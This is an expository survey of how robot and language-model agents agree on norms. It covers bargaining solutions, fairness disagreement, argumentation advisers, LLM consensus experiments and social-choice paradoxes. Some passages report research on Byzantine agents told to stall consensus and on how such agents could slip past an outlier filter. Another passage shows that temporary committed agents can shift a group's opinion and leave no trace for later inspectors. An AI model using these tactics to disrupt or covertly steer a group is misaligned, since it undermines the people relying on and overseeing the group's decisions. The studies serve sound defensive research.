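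Suppose the pharmacy and maternity robots are negotiating the camera rule, and the hospital will ground both until they agree. Being grounded is worth 2 to the pharmacy and 1 to maternity.

| Camera rule | Value to pharmacy | Value to maternity | Product of gains from (2, 1) | Product of gains from (5.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everywhere | 9 | 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3.5 × 1 = 3.5 |
| B: corridors only | 6 | 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
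| C: never | 3 | 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 | worse than no deal for the pharmacy |

With fallbacks of (2, 1), the robots should record only in corridors. Now suppose the pharmacy hires couriers with body cameras, so it could manage fairly well if the talks failed. Its fallback rises to 5.5, past the threshold of 5 at which the solution switches to recording everywhere. Maternity's share then drops from 5 to 2 because the pharmacy has a better alternative, even though the patients and the value of their privacy haven't changed.

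The pharmacy could get the same result by making a breakdown worse for maternity, perhaps by threatening to stop delivering its medicines. If a breakdown were worth −3 to maternity and still 2 to the pharmacy, the products would be 35 for A, 32 for B and 10 for C. Under this solution, a party can therefore gain by making threats as well as by having better alternatives.

The standard form of the solution also lets the parties agree on a lottery. With fallbacks of (2, 1), no lottery beats option B. With fallbacks of (5.5, 1), the best agreement is to record everywhere with probability 7/12 and only in corridors otherwise, which gives each side an expected gain of 2.25. This is better for maternity than option A, but the pharmacy still gets a more favourable norm because of its fallback.

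The disagreement point is often the norm already in force. If the robots currently record everywhere, the pharmacy gets 9 without a deal, and neither B nor C would give it more. Maternity could still persuade the pharmacy to change the norm by conceding something else, such as priority at the lifts, but if it has nothing to offer, the old norm stays.

When agents choose by the product of gains, the winning option does not depend on the scale each agent uses. If the maternity robot doubled all its reported values, including its value for no deal, every product would double and the same option would win. This is useful when the scores come from separate programs, since there may be no sensible way to compare a pharmacy robot's 6 with a maternity robot's 6.

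### Disagreement about what is fair

Two agents may both want a fair agreement and still disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose that both get zero if they fail to agree, and that they are choosing between norms worth (10, 3) and (5, 5). The first norm has the higher Nash product, at 30 against 25. A rule that maximises the smaller gain selects the second, because 5 is more than 3. Each agent can therefore defend the norm it prefers on principle. The second rule also depends on the agents' scales being comparable. If the second agent's numbers doubled, the norms would be worth (10, 6) and (5, 10), and the same rule would select the first.

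*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in agents that different principals have trained separately. For example, two companies might build negotiating programs with different ideas of fairness and discover the mismatch only when the programs meet. The paper's simplest example adapts a well-known game in which two people want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

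Three reasonable principles lead to three different choices. Maximizing the total payoff favours Bach, with 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Maximizing the smaller payoff favours Stravinsky, with 2 against 1 for Bach. Maximizing the Nash product favours tossing a coin that both agents can see, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If one agent maximizes the total and the other maximizes the smaller payoff, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

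Some conflicts of interest lack this feature. If Bach were worth (3, 2) and Stravinsky (2, 3), every principle that treats the two people alike would imply a coin toss, provided they could coordinate on one. Some proposals are also hard to defend on any such principle. Between outcomes worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum, so an agent that insists on it is being selfish. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on unequal games where at least two outcomes are defensible.

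In a richer game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect some coins only together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect certain coins of its own colour by itself. To maximise their total reward, the agents must always collect the joint coins. A more equal arrangement lets the agent that gains less occasionally take a coin of its own without retaliation. One of the learning methods in the study cooperates according to a chosen principle and punishes departures from it. If that principle is to maximise the total, an agent using this method will treat its partner's compensation as cheating.

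Stastny and colleagues found that standard methods for learning to cooperate often fail in these unequal games, so they built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Such an agent might accept either the highest total or the more equal split, and cooperate if its partner accepts one of them too. This significantly increased cooperation, but an agent that accepts only the principle that suits it can exploit a flexible one. If the flexible agent becomes stubborn to protect itself, the two can again end up at different concerts. Principals could avoid some of this by agreeing on a principle of fairness before deployment, but they would have to negotiate that principle first.

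### Settling a conflict by argument

So far the agents have bargained over numbers or traded concessions. They can also give reasons, and an argument may fail because of a fact unrelated to anyone's bargaining power. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed a moral adviser for machines on this basis in *Building Jiminy Cricket*. Inside the machine, a separate program represents each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the law, and holds that stakeholder's norms and the values they serve. The programs are needed because a machine may have to decide too quickly to consult the people themselves, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out.

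The worked example is a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana, in a place where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and the police. There are five arguments about calling the police:

- The parents' argument is that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, that the house should tell parents about bad behaviour, and that once they know, it should leave the police out of it.
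- The law's argument is that a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and that the house should report illegal acts to the police.
- The manufacturer's argument is that a company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- The teenager's argument is that medical use would not count as illegal.
- The sensors' evidence is that the use is recreational.

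The system works out which sets of arguments are acceptable. A set is acceptable if none of its members attacks another, and if the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The teenager's argument attacks the step from smoking to illegality, which would defeat the law's argument. But the sensors' evidence defeats the teenager's argument, and nothing attacks the evidence. Two acceptable sets remain. Under the one that contains the law's argument and the evidence, the house calls the police. Under the one that contains the parents' argument, the manufacturer's argument and the evidence, it doesn't.

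If the sensors had shown medical use, the house would have accepted the teenager's argument, rejected the law's, and not involved the police. It would not have had to weigh one value against another. The method's strength is that a relevant fact can settle the matter without anyone having to concede. The system can also explain its decision by listing the arguments against it and what defeated each one.

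With recreational use, however, the argument ends in a tie, and the system has to compare the values behind the two sets. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking in which legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health, and they consider two ways to compare sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value on the parents' side, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and the tie remains.

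The ranking therefore decides the hard part of the case. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a machine that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes above the regulators' guidelines. But with legality ranked highest, the democratic principle puts the law above both the manufacturer and the parents in this case. If privacy ranked above legality, the same principle would keep the police out of it. The stakeholders argue about the norms but not about the ranking, which the design takes as given.

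*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) developed the design further. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* summarises it, the adviser first checks whether the arguments already resolve the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, and only if that fails does it apply rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context. In the smart home, combining norms could remove the manufacturer's objection to calling the police, because the manufacturer opposes reporting customers unless the law requires it, and here the law does. The parents would still object, so the house would need a rule of precedence. In the hospital, such a rule might favour maternity inside the wards and the pharmacy near the drug store, and somebody would have to write it before the robots' first conflict.

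## Can language-model agents reach consensus by discussion?

The negotiating agents described so far follow fixed rules for making offers or weighing arguments. Language-model agents can also talk in ordinary language until they all accept the same norm. But they may never agree, or they may agree so readily that their agreement is poor evidence that the norm is a good one.

### What a consensus protocol must deliver

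A consensus protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages until a group has made one decision. It should ensure agreement (all honest agents end up with the same option), validity (usually, that an honest agent proposed that option) and termination (the process finishes). Robots programmed always to choose option A would agree immediately, but they would not satisfy validity, because they would choose A even if none of them had proposed it.

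Byzantine agents make consensus difficult because they may behave arbitrarily, either through a fault or because someone wants to disrupt the group. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result for groups in which every agent can message every other and messages arrive reliably and on time. In such a group, a protocol can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine agents if and only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members. The hospital's nine robots could therefore tolerate two Byzantine robots, while its original three could not tolerate any.

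Three robots are too few if one of them may be dishonest. Suppose the laboratory robot tells the pharmacy robot that it supports option A, but the maternity robot reports that the laboratory robot told it C. The pharmacy robot cannot tell whether the laboratory robot gave two different answers or the maternity robot is lying. With a fourth robot, the honest ones can compare more reports and outvote the false one. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, so a group of chatting language models may still fail to agree.

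### Groups that never settle

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave language-model agents a very easy version of the problem. The agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and none had a stake in which number it was. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, it announced a number and a short justification to all the others, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A consensus was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

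Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B groups also succeeded less often when their instructions warned of possible Byzantine agents, even though there were none (59.1%, compared with 75.4% without the warning).

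A few lines of code would have solved this version of the task. Each agent could announce its starting number, and in the next round they could all adopt the lowest. The language models had no such shared rule and had to find one through conversation.

The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs timed out, and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. This is partly because the researchers had told the Byzantine agents that a timeout counted as a win and that voting to continue was usually best. With four Byzantine agents, every honest agent also had to vote to stop before the game could end. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a Byzantine agent that tries to bring about a particular result.

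When the decision concerns a norm, though, an agent that favours the norm already in force may only need to stall.

Berdoz and colleagues' definition of validity also fits numbers better than norms. In the Nova example, the hospital and the agency agreed on a norm that neither had proposed at the start. Under this definition, their compromise would have been invalid.

### Discarding extreme proposals

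Anand and Pappas tested whether a classical remedy would help. A filter removes the B lowest and B highest of the other agents' numbers, and the language model sees only the rest before choosing its next number.

A similar number game used 15 honest agents and a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. By the 3B + 1 rule, agreement is achievable with up to seven Byzantine agents, but unfiltered groups often failed with far fewer. With four, unfiltered groups agreed in 3 of 10 trials at the standard setting, while filtered groups agreed in all 10. The filter helped even when there were no Byzantine agents. Removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised success from 6 of 10 trials to all 10, presumably because the remaining numbers were closer together.

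These results somewhat overstate how well the filter works. The Byzantine agents had instructions to pull the group towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes, and they did not know about the filter. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. They also counted any number shared by all the honest agents as valid, even if none of them had started with it. In a second test, on a network where some agents could not message each other, the filter added little because unfiltered groups already did well.

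The filter can also discard honest proposals, which is a problem for norms. Suppose seven robots propose corridor speed limits of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 5 metres per second, and up to two of the robots may be Byzantine. The filter removes the two lowest and the two highest proposals, leaving 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. If the faulty proposals were 0.1 and 5, the filter has also removed the maternity robot's honest request for 0.6. This does no harm when nobody cares which number is chosen, but an unusual proposal for a norm may come from the only department that knows about a danger.

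Norms written in ordinary language cannot be sorted from lowest to highest either. A filter could instead reject proposals whose meaning is far from the rest, but Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found that honest agents' explanations varied so widely that deliberately distorted ones fell within their normal range. A stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest explanations about twentyfold, which made the distorted ones stand out. Robots that filled in fields for place, time and purpose would therefore be easier to protect than robots that wrote paragraphs. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts filtering to natural language by having each agent assess its confidence in the messages it receives, but it does so for tasks with objectively verifiable answers, which choosing a rule about cameras does not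 have.

### Stronger models

Better models have much less difficulty reaching consensus in small groups. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 4 to 16 agents could agree on either 0 or 1 when none were Byzantine and each could message only its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in about two-thirds of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in these small networks but almost never with 100 agents. Across the benchmark's tasks, some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling their neighbours.

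A more recent test also gave the agents conflicting interests. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network where each saw only its neighbours' choices. All the agents had to agree on either red or blue within 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chose the other, and nothing otherwise.

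OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Six open models from 2024 did so in 165 of 2,160, but their games included conditions that GPT-5.6 Sol did not face. In the six conditions that they all faced, the open models succeeded in just 2 of 1,080 games. The shape of the network still mattered for the stronger model, which played 30 games in each condition:

| Network | Games won with messages to neighbours | Games won without messages |
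|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected hubs | 30 | 28 |
| "Small world", with clusters and shortcuts | 30 | 23 |
| Nine tight groups of four, joined in a ring | 18 | 0 |

In the last network, most of an agent's neighbours belong to its own small group. Once they all choose red, the agent has little reason to change, even if the next group has settled on blue. Robots that talk mainly to others on their own ward could get stuck in the same way.

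Jones and colleagues attribute GPT-5.6 Sol's success to its agents' readiness to give up their own colour and follow the majority of their neighbours. The agents also passed on news about parts of the network their neighbours could not see. Size alone did not explain success among the open models. When agents could send messages to the whole network, the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, won all 30 games against opponents described as language models, while the 72-billion-parameter version won none. Private messages made agents less successful. Mistral Large won 28 games when its agents could message only the whole network, but 13 when they could also contact individual neighbours.

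Even this game is easier than many decisions about norms, because every agent prefers its less favoured colour to no agreement. A hospital department, by contrast, may prefer no new norm to a bad one.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly models follow a majority. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's choice between two arbitrary options, and asked it to choose again. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

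P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, so it runs from −1 to 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between the same limits, and β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. A β of 3.75 matched GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. At that value, if 60% of the group favours the first option, m is 0.2 and the agent chooses that option about 82% of the time. Each switch to the majority option enlarges the majority that the next agent sees.

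The pull generally weakens as groups grow, while the pull needed for quick agreement increases. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. More capable models tended to have higher limits.

### Agreement that comes too easily

An agent that readily follows the majority helps its group agree, but it may also drop a correct objection, which can affect whether discussion is better than a vote. In consensus debates, agents revise their views until enough of them share one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tests thresholds for consensus of more than 50%, more than 66% and all agents. In voting debates, several answers stay open until a final ballot.

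*L-MAD* (2026) compared consensus with voting on legal reasoning. Consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did significantly better with models of about 8 billion. The smaller models often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed, and voting limited the damage by keeping their analyses separate for longer. Stronger models may therefore benefit from having to answer one another's objections, at least on questions whose answers someone can check.

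Conformity can also hold a whole group in a position that its members would not choose in a balanced group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They added a model's own leaning, h, to the earlier formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, so the agent leans towards the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, it chooses that opinion 69% of the time. If everyone else holds the second opinion, it chooses the first only 4% of the time. A group that starts on the second opinion can therefore stay there for a long time, even though every member leans towards the first.

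When 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When only five of the 50 started with self-identification, nearly every run ended with biological sex classification. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, the model's leaning was strong enough to bring the group back to renewables from any starting point. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck on the option they lean against in more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. "Misalignment" here means a departure from the model's leaning, which may not match what people value.

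Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. In the gender example, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. The original 50 kept the new opinion, although no agent remembered the earlier rounds. People who inspected the group afterwards would find a stable consensus but no sign of the agents that caused it.

### Why unanimity among copies is weak evidence

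Groups of copies can also develop a bias that no test of a single agent would reveal. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for naming the same letter. Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, even though each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

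In one version, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose between Q and M. With no memory, they chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter the figure was 56.3%, because the agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias grew as agents met others that had already adopted M, and groups usually settled on M.

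The share of the population that had to be committed to an alternative to overturn these conventions also varied, from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to socially sensitive word pairs and much larger simulated groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's bias, or create a new one. Single agents of four models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his". Above a certain size, all groups running on the same model that reached consensus on a given pair chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Adding agents beyond that point makes the result more predictable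 but adds no independent judgment.

Unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence when agents share errors. Suppose nine robots must judge whether corridor cameras would reduce opioid thefts, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, all nine being right is about 2,050 times as likely as all nine being wrong. Now suppose that in one case out of ten, something in their common training makes them all give the same answer, still with a 70% chance of being right, and that they judge independently in the rest. All nine being right is then only about 3.5 times as likely as all nine being wrong, and almost every unanimous mistake comes from that one case in ten. The same problem arises if copies of a model unanimously endorse a principle of fairness.

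Using several models might help, but different models do not necessarily judge independently. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes a test in which two other companies' models were given 240 histories from a similar naming game played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of this agreement may have arisen because the histories pointed clearly to one choice. The models that Flint and colleagues tested diverged once they interacted. A hospital would therefore have to compare its robots' models on questions about recording and privacy, both alone and in groups, before treating their agreement as independent support for a norm.

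## What goes wrong when judgments about norms are combined?

Robots that judge independently provide better evidence than copies that repeat one another's judgments, but their views can be harder to combine. Each robot may have a consistent view of the hospital's norms while the majority view contradicts itself. Such failures are a central concern of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into collective ones.

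### Three paradoxes

Suppose the hospital has only its original three robots, and they rank the camera rules as follows.

| Robot | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | A: everywhere | B: corridors only | C: never |
| Laboratory | B: corridors only | C: never | A: everywhere |
| Maternity | C: never | A: everywhere | B: corridors only |

The maternity robot would prefer no recording. If some areas must be recorded, it prefers recording everywhere, because robots that switch their cameras on and off at every doorway deliver its supplies late.

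The pharmacy and maternity robots prefer A to B, the pharmacy and laboratory robots prefer B to C, and the laboratory and maternity robots prefer C to A. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three robots prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings. Plurality voting and the Borda rule both produce a three-way tie, since each option has one first place and three Borda points.

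Yes-or-no judgments can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the hospital's policy allows robots to record if and only if safety requires the footage and the patients have consented.

| Robot | Does safety require footage? | Have patients consented? | May robots record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory | Yes | No | No |
| Maternity | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

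Each robot applies the policy correctly, yet the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the permission that follows from them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) traces the problem to work on courts by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. In their example, three judges must decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she is therefore liable.

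This problem is called the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma, although Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, argues that these are different problems. One difference is that in the discursive dilemma the members also vote on the rule that connects the conditions to the conclusion. This distinction doesn't matter in the hospital example, because all three robots accept the policy.

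Suppose the robots vote separately on three new norms: wait for stretchers at every junction, slow to walking pace near patients, and ask permission at every ward door. The pharmacy robot votes for the first and second, the laboratory robot for the first and third, and the maternity robot for the second and third. Each norm passes by two votes to one, so the hospital adopts all three, even though no robot voted for all three.

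This may be harmless, but it becomes a problem if, for example, a robot can finish its round on one battery charge under any two of the norms but not under all three. Every ballot then describes a workable set of norms, but the vote produces an unworkable one. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) describes a larger case in which 13 voters fill three offices. All of them want to avoid one combination of parties and none votes for it, but it wins because each office is decided by a separate majority vote. When voters have preferences over whole combinations, the winning combination can even be one that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other combination.

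### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's cycle shows that majority voting on pairs of options can fail. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking could do better. In their modern form, his conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method must work for every possible combination of rankings. The hospital can't exclude the maternity robot's ranking because it causes trouble.
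- Social ordering: the result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every robot prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how each robot ranks A against B. What the robots think of C must not affect it.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no robot whose strict preferences always become the group's.

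Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when two or more voters rank three or more options.

The hospital's cycle can show why the conditions conflict. A set of robots is decisive if the group ranking must follow them whenever they all agree. By weak Pareto, the three robots together are decisive. Suppose the pharmacy and laboratory robots are also decisive as a pair. Both prefer B to C, so B must rank above C. If A ranks above C, the group ranking follows the pharmacy robot against both of the others on that pair of options. If A doesn't rank above C, it must rank below B, because B ranks above C. The group ranking then follows the laboratory robot against both of the others on A and B. By independence, in either case the ranking would still follow that robot against the other two on the same pair, however any of them ranked the third option.

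A robot that can win one contest in this way can win every contest. Suppose the pharmacy robot wins on A against C. Suppose also that it ranks A first, C second and B third, while the others put C first and rank A and B however they like. The combined ranking must put A above C because the pharmacy robot wins that contest, and C above B because every robot agrees on that. It therefore puts A above B, regardless of how the other robots rank those two. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that the pharmacy robot is a dictator.

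The argument began by assuming that a pair of robots was decisive. If we split all three robots into a pair and a single robot and reason in the same way, one of the two must be decisive. If it is the single robot, that robot is a dictator. If it is the pair, the earlier argument shows that one of its members is a dictator.

The Borda rule avoids this problem by giving up independence. In the hospital's cycle, A and B tie on three points each. If the laboratory robot moves C from second place to last, A rises to four points and B stays on three. A now beats B, although no robot has changed its mind about which of the two is better. This result is defensible, though it looks arbitrary. A robot that ranks C between B and A may dislike A more than a robot that ranks A immediately after B does, and a method that satisfies independence has to ignore that evidence.

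A method could also use scores instead of rankings. Amartya Sen, another economist, took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective choices. But one robot's scores may not be comparable with another's, as in a negotiation, and Arrow doubted that such comparisons meant anything even between people.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only method for two options that meets four conditions. It accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to extra support, which never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. Majority rule therefore has a strong claim to be fair when a hospital votes yes or no on one isolated norm.

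Most social choice theorists now treat Arrow's theorem as a guide to what each method of combining preferences gives up. The political scientist William Riker concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) argues that there are too many ways to combine individual decisions and that they can lead to different results, which is almost the reverse of Riker's view.

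### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a similar theorem about yes-or-no judgments in 2002. It launched research on judgment aggregation, the branch of social choice theory that combines judgments on logically connected statements. The theorem applies when a group judges at least two basic statements and a suitable compound of them, as in the hospital's camera policy. No method can then meet all of these conditions:

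- Universal domain: the method must accept every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group must accept either each statement or its negation, and its judgments must not contradict one another.
- Anonymity: exchanging two robots' ballots must not change the result.
- Systematicity: if the same robots support two statements, the group must treat both statements alike, and it must apply the same standard from one vote to the next.

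Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, and that a given number has the same effect for every statement. In the hospital, each of three statements has the support of two robots: safety requires footage, patients have consented, and robots may not record. The method must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts its own policy. If it accepts none, the group has to accept that safety does not require footage, that patients have not consented, and that robots may record, which also contradicts the policy.

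The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold can't solve the problem. For example, if acceptance required all three votes, the group would have no view on any of the three questions, because it would accept neither the statement nor its negation.

Endriss and colleagues consider anonymity uncontroversial but call the two parts of systematicity "much more debatable". Their doubt is reasonable for norms. A hospital might accept a simple majority on whether safety requires footage but want more support before concluding that patients have consented, since a mistake about consent harms people who have no robot.

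The same difficulty arises when agents vote on arguments instead of statements. In the smart-home example, a program worked out which arguments about calling the police were acceptable together. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that each make their own acceptable selection and then vote on the arguments one at a time. The combined selection can be unacceptable, and similar impossibility theorems hold. A coherent result is guaranteed only under certain restrictions on which arguments attack each other.

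### Norms that protect a personal sphere

Some norms give people the final say over their own affairs, for example by letting each department decide whether anyone may film its rooms. Sen showed that even a very modest right of this kind can conflict with a unanimous preference. In Sen's example of such a right, which Mishra (2023) recalls in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even if most people would prefer white.

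According to Sen's theorem, no method of choosing can meet three conditions at once. The method must work for all combinations of preferences, and it must never choose an option if everyone prefers the same alternative. It must also respect "minimal liberalism", which means that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

Suppose the pharmacy and maternity robots have to decide whether a spare camera goes in maternity's staff room, in the pharmacy's storeroom, or nowhere. The pharmacy robot suspects that opioids disappear on the maternity ward, so it ranks the staff room first, the storeroom second and nowhere last. The maternity robot ranks nowhere first. It ranks the staff room second and the storeroom last because it doesn't trust the pharmacy with footage.

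Maternity has the final say on filming its own room, the staff room, and would rather film nowhere, so that rules out the staff room. The pharmacy has the same right over the storeroom and would rather film there than nowhere, so that rules out filming nowhere. Both robots prefer filming the staff room to filming the storeroom, which rules out the storeroom too, so no option remains.

The robots could negotiate, with maternity and the pharmacy each giving up its right if the other does too. The camera would then go in the staff room, but the hospital would be filming nurses because of their robot's opinion about another department's storeroom. The hospital could instead ignore each robot's views about the other's room and put the camera in the storeroom, even though both robots prefer the staff room. This seems easier to defend for a norm about privacy, because the right exists to protect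 the people in the room.

The theorem shows that no method can guarantee respect for everyone's private preferences under every possible combination of preferences, but many combinations cause no conflict. If the maternity robot had preferred the storeroom to its own staff room, the camera could have gone in the storeroom without violating either right or a unanimous preference. Mishra applies the theorem to training language models on people's ratings and concludes that no model can respect every user's private preferences, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

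### Why norm sets are especially exposed

Norms often depend on the same premises. A judgment about whether patients have consented affects the camera rule and the rules on storing footage and who may watch it, so one contradictory result can cause problems for several norms. Norms can also conflict with each other. A committee can publish inconsistent opinions and carry on, but a robot has to obey all its norms at once, so if they are inconsistent it will break at least one whatever it does.

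Grandi proves that an odd number of voters can safely decide such questions one at a time by majority if and only if everything that makes a norm set acceptable can be written as a list of either-or requirements, each involving at most two norms. An example of such a requirement is "either there is no recording ban or there is no duty to report collisions with footage".

Majority voting can't adopt two norms that contradict each other if every robot's ballot is consistent. To adopt both the ban and the duty, more than half the robots must vote for the ban and more than half must vote for the duty. At least one robot must then have voted for both, which would make its ballot inconsistent.

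With three norms, there may be no robot in all three majorities. In the battery example, a different robot voted for each pair of norms, but no robot voted for all three. The other two paradoxes also depend on requirements that link three statements. For instance, a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

Even the guarantee for two norms holds only if the same robots vote on both and each robot's votes are consistent. If a hospital adopts the recording ban in spring, replaces most of its robots over the summer, and adopts the reporting duty in autumn, the two majorities might have no robot in common.

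The robots could vote on complete norm sets instead, which would keep contradictory sets off the ballot. But the result may go against the majority on every norm. Suppose five robots must choose between the current norms and a package of three changes, and each supports the package if it likes at least two of the changes. Two robots like all three changes, and the other three robots like only one each, all different. The package loses three to two, although each change has three supporters. Grandi describes this as a strict version of the Ostrogorski paradox, originally an argument against political parties.

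### Ways out of the dilemma

The hospital still has to decide whether its robots may record. One method is to have the robots vote on each condition and then apply the policy to the results. Two of the three robots accept that safety requires footage, and two accept that patients have consented, so recording is allowed. People can inspect the reasons for this decision, but it overrules the two robots that judged that recording was not allowed.

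In larger groups, this method can lead to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects. Suppose that one robot out of nine judges that both conditions for recording are met, four judge that only the first is met, and four judge that only the second is met. Each condition passes by five votes to four, so the robots may record, although eight of the nine judge that they may not.

Majority voting on separate issues can even overrule a unanimous judgment, as Endriss and colleagues show with an example that also works for the hospital. Suppose the hospital will ban night rounds if the robots wake patients, block fire exits or run out of power. Each of three robots believes that a different one of these problems occurs, so all three judge that the ban should apply. But each problem gets only one vote out of three, so the majority rejects all of them and the night rounds continue.

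The robots could instead vote only on the conclusion. They would then vote two to one to forbid recording, but the hospital would have no collective reason to give to a patient or department that objected. It would also have to decide how long to keep existing footage without a finding about consent.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) show in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* that when a conclusion requires two conditions, voting on each condition accepts the conclusion whenever a direct vote would, and sometimes when a direct vote would not. A hospital that considers wrongful recording worse than missing footage therefore has a reason to require a direct majority vote to permit recording. If either condition were enough to permit recording, voting on the conditions would be stricter.

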